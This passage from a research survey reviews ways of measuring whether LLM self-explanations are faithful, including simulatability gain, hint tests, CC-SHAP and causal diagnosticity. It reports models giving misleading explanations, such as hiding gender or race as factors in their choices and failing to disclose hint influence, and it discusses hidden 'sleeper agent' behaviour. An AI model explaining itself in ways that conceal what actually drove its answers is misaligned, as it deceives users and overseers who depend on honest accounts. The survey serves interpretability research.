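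Precision averaged about 80% on yes-or-no questions for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When Chen and colleagues forced a model to justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can detect bad explanations. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (0.01), although the raters' plausibility scores correlated with one another at 0.39. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not help people predict the model better.

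The 80% figure is hard to interpret, however, because Chen and colleagues did not measure how often people would have guessed correctly without the explanation.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues combined the comparison from Hase and colleagues with the new questions from Chen and colleagues. Their measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), works as follows:

1. The model under test answers a question and explains its answer.
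2. The researchers pick a similar question.
3. A second LLM, the predictor, sees the original question, the model's answer and the new question, and predicts the model's answer to the new one.
4. The predictor tries again with the explanation added.
5. The researchers compare both predictions with the model's real answer.

Over many questions, the score is:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

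If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80, NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or 0.33, which means the explanations removed a third of the predictor's errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.933 gives the same score. An NSG of 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse. When the predictor is already accurate without explanations, the denominator is small, so a few lucky or unlucky predictions can change the score a lot.

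Since the predictor sees the original answer both times, an explanation that merely repeats it adds no information.

The result depends heavily on the choice of new questions. Changing one concept at a time, as Matton and colleagues did, can produce impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues applied that method to their own data, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had reached menopause after 40. Questions that an LLM invents can stray too far from the original. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model compares weights to conclude that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and the follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. An observer may understand the model's reasoning and still not know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

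Mayne and colleagues therefore took pairs of similar records from six real tabular datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover and bank marketing. The two records in each pair differed in at most two entries. A seventh dataset consisted of dilemmas for self-driving cars, which the researchers generated from templates. They used 1,000 pairs from each dataset, or 7,000 in total.

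### How much explanations helped

In January 2026, Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, using five LLMs as predictors. Explanations improved prediction accuracy for every model, by 4 to 11 percentage points. NSG ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 35%. Very small models had the lowest NSG, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not consistently better, and more reasoning effort made little difference.

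The explanations helped predict the models' answers, even though the models were often wrong about the patients. On the heart disease records, the models chose the right one of two possible answers only 48% to 61% of the time. Mayne and colleagues also asked each model how confident it was. Explanations improved predictions by 12 points when the model reported high confidence and by 4.5 points when it reported low confidence, although high-confidence answers were no more likely to be right.

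Results varied more between datasets than between most models. Average NSG was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the self-driving car dilemmas, where explanations from six of the smaller models made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30% on the dilemmas.

One dilemma involved a car with failed brakes. It could go straight on, hitting a barrier and killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, but the explanation did not mention gender. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and gave a similar explanation.

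Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" when all five predictors get the case wrong after reading it, as they did here. About 15% of the smallest model's explanations were highly misleading, compared with 6% to 9% for the larger models. Some predictors might have been wrong without the explanation too, so these figures do not show how often an explanation caused the error.

In the income task, highly misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when race or sex did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had trouble explaining how they used the most relevant facts. The wider results do not support the idea that models mostly hide prejudice, as the car dilemma might suggest. In one of the exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married executive earned more than $50,000, and cited her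 occupation. It gave the opposite answer for a Black, divorced woman with the same job, although its explanation of the first prediction had mentioned neither race nor marital status.

Models sometimes answer the same question differently when asked twice, and no explanation could help an observer predict this random variation. To measure its effect, Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions many times. An observer who always knew the most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were 36% and 35%, so random variation accounts for only part of the shortfall from 100%.

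### Whether models know something special about themselves

An explanation might also help by discussing the problem in a way that makes any model's answer easier to guess. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models from each family.

| Family of the model under test | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
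|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, predictors were more accurate when they read a model's own explanation than when they read another model's, even if the other model was stronger. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation was mainly that she had joined recently, and Sonnet's was mainly that her salary was low for someone of her age and education. In a changed version of the case, she had worked there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right about each model when they read its own explanation, and wrong when they read the other model's.

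Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of how they decide. In an informal summary of the paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues say models may instead have learned facts about their own behaviour during training, without being able to observe their reasoning.

But the advantage is small, because the other model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the gain. That part of the gain can still be useful, since two models that give the same answer may well share the same criteria, and either can then describe them. However, a high NSG is weak evidence that a model has reported on its own reasoning.

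Part of the gain also came from correcting the predictors' tendency to assume that a changed record would change the model's answer. When the model kept its answer, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. Any reasonable argument for the original answer might have had a similar effect, whichever model wrote it.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a larger difference with reasoning traces. Small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and an LLM judge predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. Traces from Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by 18 points on average, so about three quarters of the benefit carried over. Much of the useful information in the traces was probably about the passage.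 For example, one trace included the fact that the text mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which would help anyone predict how a careful reader would answer.

### Whether older tests stop working as models improve

Mayne and colleagues developed NSG partly because they think earlier tests are becoming less useful. A hidden hint can expose an unfaithful explanation only if the model follows the hint, and tests for faulty reasoning work only if the model makes mistakes. Better models follow fewer hints and make fewer mistakes, so these tests find fewer unfaithful explanations, whether or not the explanations have improved. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem. NSG avoids it because even an excellent model has to change its answer when the relevant facts change.

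Hints still work despite this trend, as the replication with thirty models showed. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested two sets of hints on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. One set changed the model's answers to exam questions 35% of the time and the other 16%. Hint tests also check whether a model's explanation discloses an influence that the model should have ignored. NSG may miss this because Mayne and colleagues' records contained no flattery, leaked answers or appeals to authority.

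NSG can also become less informative as predictors improve. The three weaker predictors gained 11 to 12 points from explanations, while the two stronger ones gained only about 5. The stronger predictors had fewer errors to correct, and they also corrected a smaller share of them, just under a quarter compared with about a third for the weaker ones. A model's NSG could therefore fall just because researchers switched to a better predictor, so scores are comparable only when the predictors are the same.

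### Human readers

The predictors in these experiments were LLMs, but people also took part in an earlier experiment, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026). It used general-knowledge questions with yes-or-no answers, and seven ways of producing a follow-up question. Three different LLMs wrote one set each. For the other four sets, Hong and Roth made a specific kind of change:

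- They reversed an assumption, for example by asking about a president of France instead of a king.
- They replaced a key term with a synonym or a broader term.
- They changed a quantity, such as "all birds" to "some birds".
- They added background facts.

Two LLM judges predicted the models' answers with and without explanations. Explanations improved the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. The stronger judge had less room to improve: when the question came with background facts, it was right 63% of the time without any explanation, compared with 41% for the weaker one. Follow-up questions that replaced a term often produced the largest gains for the weaker judge, while those that changed a quantity produced some of the largest for the stronger one. A researcher could therefore make the same explanations look more or less useful by choosing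 different questions or a different judge.

The 28 human volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Since they were considering each question for a second time, the explanation may not fully account for either increase.

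Accuracy before the explanation ranged from 36% when an assumption was reversed to 82% when a quantity changed. The explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +6 percentage points, depending on the kind of question. Each kind had 100 predictions, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Some participants found a rule in the explanation and applied it. One read that a programme offers free or cheap lunches to eligible students, and inferred that GPT-4 would say few students are guaranteed lunch at school. Persuasive details misled others. One explanation compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

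These results make it risky to use LLM judges in place of people. The judges gained 15 to 30 points, while the people gained 2. An LLM judge made the same prediction as a participant only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Hong and Roth also report how often the judges guessed at all, and some of the judges' gain may come from guessing more often once they had an explanation. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but their participants had to decide what an explanation implied, which is easier to define than what a model will say.

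### Training models to be predictable

Researchers can reward a model for writing explanations that help an observer predict its behavior. Hase and Potts did this with reasoning traces. In one version, they added a hint to a question, such as the user's own opinion. A second LLM read the model's trace and predicted what the model would have answered without the hint. If the prediction was wrong, the model had to rewrite its trace to say whether the hint had influenced it. Training then made the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely. The model could still follow hints, as long as its trace showed that it was doing so.

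For example, a woman asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and said she thought it was not. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her and called the act minor. After training, it gave the same answer, but wrote in its trace that people would usually consider the act unacceptable and that it was adjusting its response to fit her view. This later trace matched what the model did when she gave no opinion.

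On one dataset, the observer at first caught only 12% of the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. After training, it caught 87%, and it raised a false alarm in fewer than 3% of the cases in which the hint had not changed the answer. The low false alarm rate shows that the model did not score well simply by saying that every hint had changed its answer. Asking models to be faithful, or telling them exactly how the test worked, helped much less than training.

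When Hase and Potts trained models on ordinary follow-up questions instead of hints, predictions improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, predictions improved even for an observer who did not see the trace, because the model's answers had become more consistent. This makes the model easier to predict without making its explanations more faithful. Training on hints did not help with ordinary questions, or vice versa. Models also learned much less about hints against an option than about hints in favour of one. So far, training seems to have taught models to report certain kinds of influence, with little sign of a general ability to describe their own reasoning.

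### Faithful explanations that do not help

A faithful explanation can still get a low score, because the observer may already be able to predict the model without it. For example, a cardiologist may look at a patient's test results and correctly expect the model to diagnose heart disease. An LLM predictor can similarly answer the question itself and assume that the model will agree. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises this objection in its subtitle, "LLM Simulators Can Bypass Explanations".

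Researchers have tried two remedies. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which uses NSG, instructs the predictor to forecast the other model's behaviour rather than answer the question itself. Hase and Potts filtered their ordinary follow-up questions, keeping only those on which the model and the observer disagreed about the right answer. The observer then needs the explanation, but the questions no longer represent the cases users normally meet.

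Explanations also help less when the answer depends on knowing a particular fact. A model's explanation of how it knows the capital of Peru may be completely faithful but still not show whether the model knows the capital of Chad. Hase and Potts saw no improvement from training on ordinary follow-ups to MMLU, a test that relies heavily on factual knowledge.

The form of an explanation also affects how well it helps a judge predict the model. In Hong and Roth's experiment with Wikipedia passages, a program found the sentence that had most influenced Llama 3's answer. A plain statement that the model relied on that sentence improved the judge's predictions by 17 points. When an LLM rewrote the same information as a more fluent sentence, the gain fell to 2 points.

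Length can have a similar effect. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations written for the user helped predictors more than the full reasoning traces, which were about five times as long. But in Hong and Roth's experiment with passages, traces helped more, with gains of 18 to 24 points compared with 3 to 4 for post-hoc explanations. Those traces came from small models reasoning about a short text, and they may have pointed the judge to passages it needed for the next question.

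Finally, a model may honestly report that it had no good reason. In one of the car dilemmas, both options would kill five people, and GPT-5.2 wrote that it chose the first "arbitrarily". If that was true, the explanation was faithful but gave the predictor no basis for a prediction. To check, researchers would have to give the model the same dilemma many times and see whether it chose each option about equally often. Mayne and colleagues could not do this check because they recorded only one answer to each question in their main experiment.

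## Whether faithfulness scores measure faithfulness

Researchers can't check a faithfulness score against the correct value on an ordinary model, because nobody knows the model's real reasons. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) therefore treats all existing metrics as proxies for faithfulness, with no gold standard among them.

### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the usual tests measure something other than faithfulness. Their argument runs as follows:

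1. A faithful explanation accurately describes the process that produced the model's answer.
2. The tests use only what goes into the model and what comes out. Researchers change an input or an explanation and check whether the model's answers and explanations still fit together.
3. Different internal processes can produce the same fit. The parts of the model that write the explanation may have little in common with the parts that chose the answer.
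4. Passing a test therefore shows that a model is self-consistent. A faithful model has to be self-consistent, but an unfaithful one can be too.

The paper's extreme case is a "sleeper agent", a model that seems consistent but has hidden behaviour. The paper compares the tester to a policeman who questions a suspect for hours. If the story holds up, the policeman may just not have asked the right question yet. Examining the inside of the model would be more like using a lie detector, but the paper concedes that nobody has settled how similar the two processes must be for an explanation to count as faithful.

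The third step is hard to dispute. The fourth is weaker because a faithful explanation can fail a particular test, as with the 75-year-old for whom either age or angina alone was enough for the diagnosis.

Parcalabescu and Frank also ran eight existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks. On the e-SNLI sentence pairs, the pass rate for Llama 2 7B's explanations ranged from 1% on a hint test to 65% on the inserted-word test. Part of this gap arises because the hint test covers reasoning traces and the inserted-word test covers post-hoc explanations, but pass rates on the tests of traces alone still ranged from 1% to 58%.

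GPT-2, a much weaker model, mostly gave the same answer whatever the researchers changed. On e-SNLI, it scored 100% on the hint test and the test that rewords the trace, which count an unchanged answer as faithful, and 0% on the tests that cut the trace short, add a mistake or replace the trace with dots, which count an unchanged answer as unfaithful. A researcher who ran only one test could have reached almost any conclusion about these models, though the disagreements do not prove that every test is wrong.

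### Comparing what influenced the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank proposed their own measure, CC-SHAP, which compares the words that influenced the answer with the words that influenced the explanation. It works in four steps:

1. A program hides random groups of words in the question and records how the probability of the model's answer changes. From this it estimates a contribution φⱼ for each word j, which is negative if the word made the answer less likely.
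2. It divides each contribution by the total size of all contributions: rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|.
3. It repeats both steps for every word of the explanation and averages the results, which gives each word in the question one contribution to the explanation as a whole.
4. It computes the cosine similarity of the two lists of contributions. This is 1 if they have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

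Suppose a patient's age, chest pain and cholesterol contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to a diagnosis. If they contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the explanation, CC-SHAP is 0.98. If they contribute 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, it falls to 0.46.

CC-SHAP works for both traces and post-hoc explanations, without anyone having to write altered questions. It takes about four minutes per example. When the researchers repeated their experiments, CC-SHAP scores barely changed, while scores on the other tests varied considerably because the models wrote different explanations each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites this randomness as a reason why existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations. The tests rely on the assumption that the same predictions imply the same reasoning, which is hard to apply when one model gives different answers to the same input.

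The objection also applies to CC-SHAP, as Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge. CC-SHAP uses more information about how the model processes the question, but it still measures consistency and does not take the explanation's meaning into account. If a patient's age determined the model's diagnosis and the model wrote, "The patient's age played no part," age would strongly influence that sentence too, so the score could be high even though the sentence was false.

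Other metrics measure more of what happens inside the model. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses activation patching, in which researchers copy internal signals from one run of a model into another to see which ones affect the output. The metric then compares the signals that affect the answer with those that affect the explanation.

Another approach, unlearning, trains the model to forget the content of one step in its reasoning trace. If the answer then changes, the model presumably relied on that content. But in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues also made models forget irrelevant facts and text with shuffled words, and still obtained substantial faithfulness scores. Some answers may therefore change because the extra training disturbs the model, so access to a model's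 internals does not guarantee a valid test.

### Whether consistency is enough

Some researchers accept that their tests measure consistency and think consistency is worth having. Mayne and colleagues argue that users value explanations mainly because they show how a model will behave on similar inputs. If the model's behaviour keeps matching its explanations, a doctor, for example, can use them without knowing the calculations behind them. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes using such tests to train models as well as to evaluate them.

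This reply is convincing when the test cases resemble the cases that users will meet. A hospital that checks explanations on ordinary patients learns how far to trust them for similar patients. The reply is less convincing for an investigator who suspects a hidden motive or a rare trigger, because nobody may have thought to test the important cases.

### Models whose reasons researchers know

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to create the missing cases in which it is known whether an explanation is faithful. They gave one copy of a model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and another the false fact that she is a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both copies should say no, but for different reasons. For the first copy, an explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful and one that calls her a lawyer is not.

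A metric then scores both explanations for the first copy. It earns 1 point if the faithful explanation scores higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the unfaithful one scores higher. The average over all pairs is its causal diagnosticity:

D = (correct rankings + ½ × ties) / number of pairs

Random scores would give 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava used four tasks:

- **Fact-checking** has yes-or-no questions like the one about Rihanna.
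- **Analogies** ask, for example, which country completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to". One copy can use the fact that both cities are capitals. The other copy has a different capital for France, and can use only the fact that Paris is a French city.
- **Object counting** asks how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and it stays two if an edit makes the countertop a fruit and the grape furniture.
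- **Multi-step reasoning** has 200 questions that depend on several facts. The researchers change a fact in a way that leaves the answer the same.

The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 7B, followed by those for Gemma 2 9B.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Post-hoc explanations* | | | | |
| CC-SHAP | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.66 |
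| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
| *Reasoning traces* | | | | |
| Cutting the trace short | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Replacing it with dots | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Rewording it | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
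| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |

Replacing the trace with dots was the only method that did significantly better than chance on every task with both models. Simulatability stayed at chance, probably because the observer predicted the answer to the original question and both explanations in a pair supported the same answer, so most pairs would tie. This result is therefore weak evidence about Normalized Simulatability Gain, which uses new questions.

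The dots worked only when the researchers measured the change in the answer's probability. When they recorded only whether the answer changed, as in the original test, Qwen's result on fact-checking fell from 0.83 to 0.50.

The dots also succeed for a fairly simple reason. The score is the drop in the answer's probability when dots replace the explanation. The dots are much the same for both explanations in a pair, so the explanation that makes the answer more probable scores higher. Repeating a fact from the prompt often makes the answer more probable, and in the main experiments the researchers put the false facts in the prompt. The metric can detect that an explanation agrees with a stated fact, but this is still close to self-consistency.

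### Whether the edit installs the intended reason

The rankings are informative only if the edited model uses the new fact. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured how predictable each explanation was to the model, assuming that the faithful one should be more predictable. It was more predictable in nearly all the fact-checking pairs but in fewer than half the analogy pairs. The models had probably learned the real capitals too well for a line in the prompt to override them. CC-SHAP's 0.94 on the analogy task is hard to interpret because the supposedly faithful explanation may not have been faithful.

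They also tried MEMIT, which changes facts in the model's weights. By the same check, MEMIT worked better than prompting on analogies and counting but much worse on fact-checking. With MEMIT, replacing Qwen's traces with dots scored 0.77 on analogies but only 0.50 on counting, compared with 0.63 when the edit was in the prompt.

The researchers wrote the explanations in the main experiments to match the edits. When Qwen wrote its own, the dots' scores fell to between 0.49 and 0.53 on all four tasks, and rewording the trace became the best method overall. But Qwen's explanations often did not reflect the edits, so the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" were less certain. The averages across tasks mostly did not differ significantly between these set-ups, but whether the dots rank first depends on the set-up.

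This evaluation does not work for many metrics. The inserted-word test requires the model to write a new explanation after each change, so it cannot use the prepared pairs. Measures that give one score for a whole dataset, such as the correlations used by Siegel, Matton and their colleagues, cannot rank two explanations of a single answer.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) instead compares metrics with its own labels for individual traces, and reports their agreement as Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). On logic questions, a metric that adds a mistake to the trace scored 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One that cuts the trace short scored between −0.15 and 0.13 across four models. Random guesses scored between −0.15 and 0.02, so many of these differences may be noise. Anyone who uses such labels also has to justify them, since a labeller has no easier way to observe the model's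 real reasons.

### Conflicting findings on model size

These problems affect even the simple question of whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. Siegel and colleagues found that they do, within each model family they tested. Matton and colleagues found the opposite tendency, with GPT-3.5 scoring higher than the newer GPT-4o. Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend between 7 and 40 billion parameters, though they could not rule one out. Mayne and colleagues found that scores rose with every increase in size in Qwen 3 and tended to rise in Gemma 3, but found no clear trend among the GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

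The studies used different models, questions and metrics. Matton and colleagues tested only three models, all of undisclosed size, so their result is weak evidence about the effect of size. Siegel and colleagues tested far more models, but on everyday questions where there is little for an explanation to conceal. None of these studies therefore justifies the general conclusion that larger models are more faithful.

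### Different metrics on the same explanations

Comparing tests on the same explanations removes some of these differences. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applied two other tests to traces that had failed a hint test. One replaced the trace with dots, and the other used unlearning. For Llama 3.2 3B, up to 60% of the traces passed the dots test, and at least half of those that the researchers could test by unlearning passed the unlearning test. Gemma 3 4B's traces passed the dots test more often and the unlearning test less often.

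The paper argues that many of the failed traces were incomplete rather than unfaithful. To test this, the researchers had the models answer each question many times. When the hint came from a professor, there was a close to 90% chance that at least one of 16 traces from Gemma mentioned it. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in the question's formatting data. The first result suggests that the model can often report the professor's influence, but a user who reads only one trace may not learn of it.

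The same test can give different results depending on how it is scored. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison of three automatic methods for deciding whether an explanation acknowledged a hint. On the same 10,276 cases, the methods produced faithfulness rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely above chance.

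In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether improving traces on one faithfulness metric also improves them on others. They had three small models write several traces per question, ranked the traces by one metric, and trained the models to write more like the highest-ranked ones. They then scored the new traces on the other metrics.

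Training on one of the four tests that alter a trace improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If the tests measured the same property, nearly all of the comparisons should have shown improvement. Training on the unlearning score improved the other metrics more reliably, in 47 of 55 comparisons. This suggests that the metrics have something in common, although it could be a general change in how the models write. Sun and colleagues found that training on the unlearning score led models to state more relevant facts in their traces, while the gains shared by the other tests came mostly from a closer match between the reasoning and the answer.

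*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* used two metrics to pick a model's most faithful explanations as examples for later prompts. The metrics often picked different explanations, which affected how much the examples improved the model's accuracy.

### What a reported score supports

Suppose a company reports that its medical model's explanations are "90% faithful". If the figure comes from the inserted-word test, it means the explanations mentioned 90% of the inserted words that changed an answer. It does not mean that 90% of the explanations are faithful, or that a doctor has a 90% chance of reading the real reasons for a given diagnosis. If the figure comes from replacing traces with dots, it means 90% of the answers changed without the trace. That test does not measure what the traces left out.

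The doctor can learn more about a particular case from a failure. If an explanation repeatedly fails a test that changes the patient's details, she knows that it left out something that affected the answer. She can act on that without settling how to define faithfulness.

A hospital that wants to compare two models should test them on the same patients, with the same changes and the same LLM judge. It should also ask whether either developer trained its model on the metric. If so, a metric that neither developer trained on would be better evidence.

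## Scoring whether an explanation is true, supported and clear

A hospital that has measured the faithfulness of a model's explanations still has to check whether they contain medical errors, whether the facts they state support the diagnosis, and whether a doctor can follow them.

### Comparing an explanation with a reference

The oldest automatic scores compare a generated text with a reference text that a person wrote. BLEU, from research on machine translation, measures how many of the generated words and short phrases also occur in the reference. ROUGE, from research on summaries, puts more weight on how much of the reference the generated text covers.

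Suppose a doctor's reference explanation is "The patient's chest pain is a sign of heart disease", and a model writes "The patient's chest pain is not a sign of heart disease". All ten words of the reference appear in the model's sentence, which has eleven. Its score on ROUGE-1, the version that counts single words, is 2 × 10 / (10 + 11), or 0.95 out of 1. BLEU also counts runs of up to four words. The added "not" breaks some of these runs, but the score is still 0.70. A correct paraphrase, "His symptoms point to coronary illness", shares no words with the reference and gets 0 on both.

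*LExT* gives a real example of a small model's answer on whether kidneys from elderly donors suit young recipients. The answer matched the expert's conclusion that survival was similar and kidney function somewhat worse, but its BLEU score was 0.08.

Newer scoring methods turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar the two lists are. Paraphrases get higher scores this way, but so does nonsense. In tests for *LExT*, a blank explanation scored 0.31, and a garbled text that mentioned a "Kubernetes lesson" scored 0.88 when compared with a doctor's explanation of pain relief for broken ribs.

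Even a perfect measure of similarity would depend on the reference explanation. One doctor may diagnose heart disease from an electrocardiogram and another from the pattern of chest pain, and an explanation that matches only one doctor's reasoning can be just as good.

### Checking each statement against evidence

Another approach splits the explanation into single statements and counts how many the evidence supports. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* describes a version for online shopping. The researchers use an LLM to extract statements from customers' reviews, then compare the explanation's statements with these, using LLMs and models that predict whether one sentence follows from another.

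A statement can be supported by its source and still be false, for example if it repeats a wrong cholesterol figure from a patient's record. A true medical fact counts as unsupported if it is missing from the record.

Marinov (2025), in *Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested four metrics of this kind. (The thesis calls support by the evidence "faithfulness".) Llama 3.1 8B judged 350 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and explained its verdicts. The metrics were:

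- FactCC, a small classifier that labels each sentence as consistent or inconsistent with the evidence.
- QAGs, which turns each sentence into a question, has a model answer it from the evidence, and compares the answer with the sentence.
- UniEval, a model trained to evaluate text, which scores the explanation as a whole.
- G-Eval, which prompts an LLM to work through a list of steps and give a score from 1 to 5.

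When Marinov added three unrelated sentences to each explanation, UniEval's average fell from 0.75 to 0.44 and FactCC's from 0.92 to 0.70. When the added sentences were instead on topic but unsupported by the evidence, UniEval's average rose to 0.78 and FactCC's to 0.94. QAGs stayed close to 0.24 in both tests. The metrics therefore missed the unsupported sentences that were on topic, which are the errors a reader is most likely to believe.

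The scores correlated weakly, if at all, with how closely an explanation resembled the one by PolitiFact's journalists. The highest correlation was 0.23, for FactCC, and UniEval's was slightly negative. G-Eval and UniEval also tended to score the LLM's explanations above the journalists', which Marinov attributes to a bias towards the style of LLM text. G-Eval may also have favoured the LLM's explanations because it ran on the same Llama model that wrote them, and the journalists' explanations may have scored lower because they used facts that were not in the evidence supplied to the metrics.

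Godbole and Jia (2025) found similar problems in a larger comparison, *Verify with Caution*, which re-evaluated five leading factuality metrics on 11 datasets. The metrics were inconsistent with one another and often misestimated a system's accuracy.

### Checking a story against a feature table

Part of this work is easier when an LLM turns a table of feature values and SHAP contributions into a story, because a program can compare the two. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, had a second LLM extract three items for every feature that a narrative mentioned:

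- its rank in order of importance;
- its sign, meaning whether it raised or lowered the predicted probability;
- its value, if the narrative gave one.

The score for each item is the share of entries that match the table. Rank scores can make a text look worse than it is, because swapping two features counts as two errors. In a narrative about four features, one swap lowers rank accuracy to 50%.

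In a small check, the extraction step flagged all 60 narratives that an LLM had written from scrambled tables and wrongly flagged one of 53 correct narratives written by people. Four LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got at least 96% of signs and between 82% and 98% of ranks right. The researchers' own narratives did no better on signs, with about 97% right.

The researchers then reversed the order of importance and every sign before giving the table to the LLM. The new table implied, for example, that scoring goals made a football team less likely to win the man-of-the-match award. The LLMs should have kept the reversed signs, but they changed between 15% and 31% of them back. On data about students, they did this most often for the number of past failures, where the reversed sign was hardest to explain. One good reason to want an explanation is to find out whether a prediction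 model has learned something absurd, and an LLM that changes signs back may hide this. Comparing the explanations with human text would hardly have revealed the reversed tables, since embedding similarity fell by about 0.01 at most.

The table also can't confirm the reasons that an LLM adds, such as that voters dislike aggressive play. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to check these with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. When they rewrote 47 such reasons to be unreasonable, perplexity rose for 42. It did not rise consistently for narratives from the reversed tables, probably because the LLMs had given plausible reasons for the false claims.

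Later work uses the three checks for other purposes. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one LLM finds errors of rank, sign and value, and another looks up the correct entries and tells the writer what to change. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* uses the checks to test whether LLMs make more errors about some social groups than others. All of this work assumes that the table is correct, which is not always safe, as Kamalov's patients with missing tests show.

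A narrative can also read well without helping its readers. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used a method whose narratives had scored 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for text quality. The narratives did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks about electricity forecasts. LLMs stood in for human readers, so the result may not hold for people.

### Whether the statements support the answer

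Suppose a model says a man doesn't have heart disease when he does. Its explanation consists of five statements: he is 62, his blood pressure is high, he gets chest pain during exercise, his resting electrocardiogram is normal, and a normal resting electrocardiogram rules out heart disease. A program that scores the share of true statements would give this explanation 0.8, because only the last statement is false, even though the diagnosis depends on it. An explanation that reached the right diagnosis but misquoted an unimportant blood pressure reading would also score 0.8.

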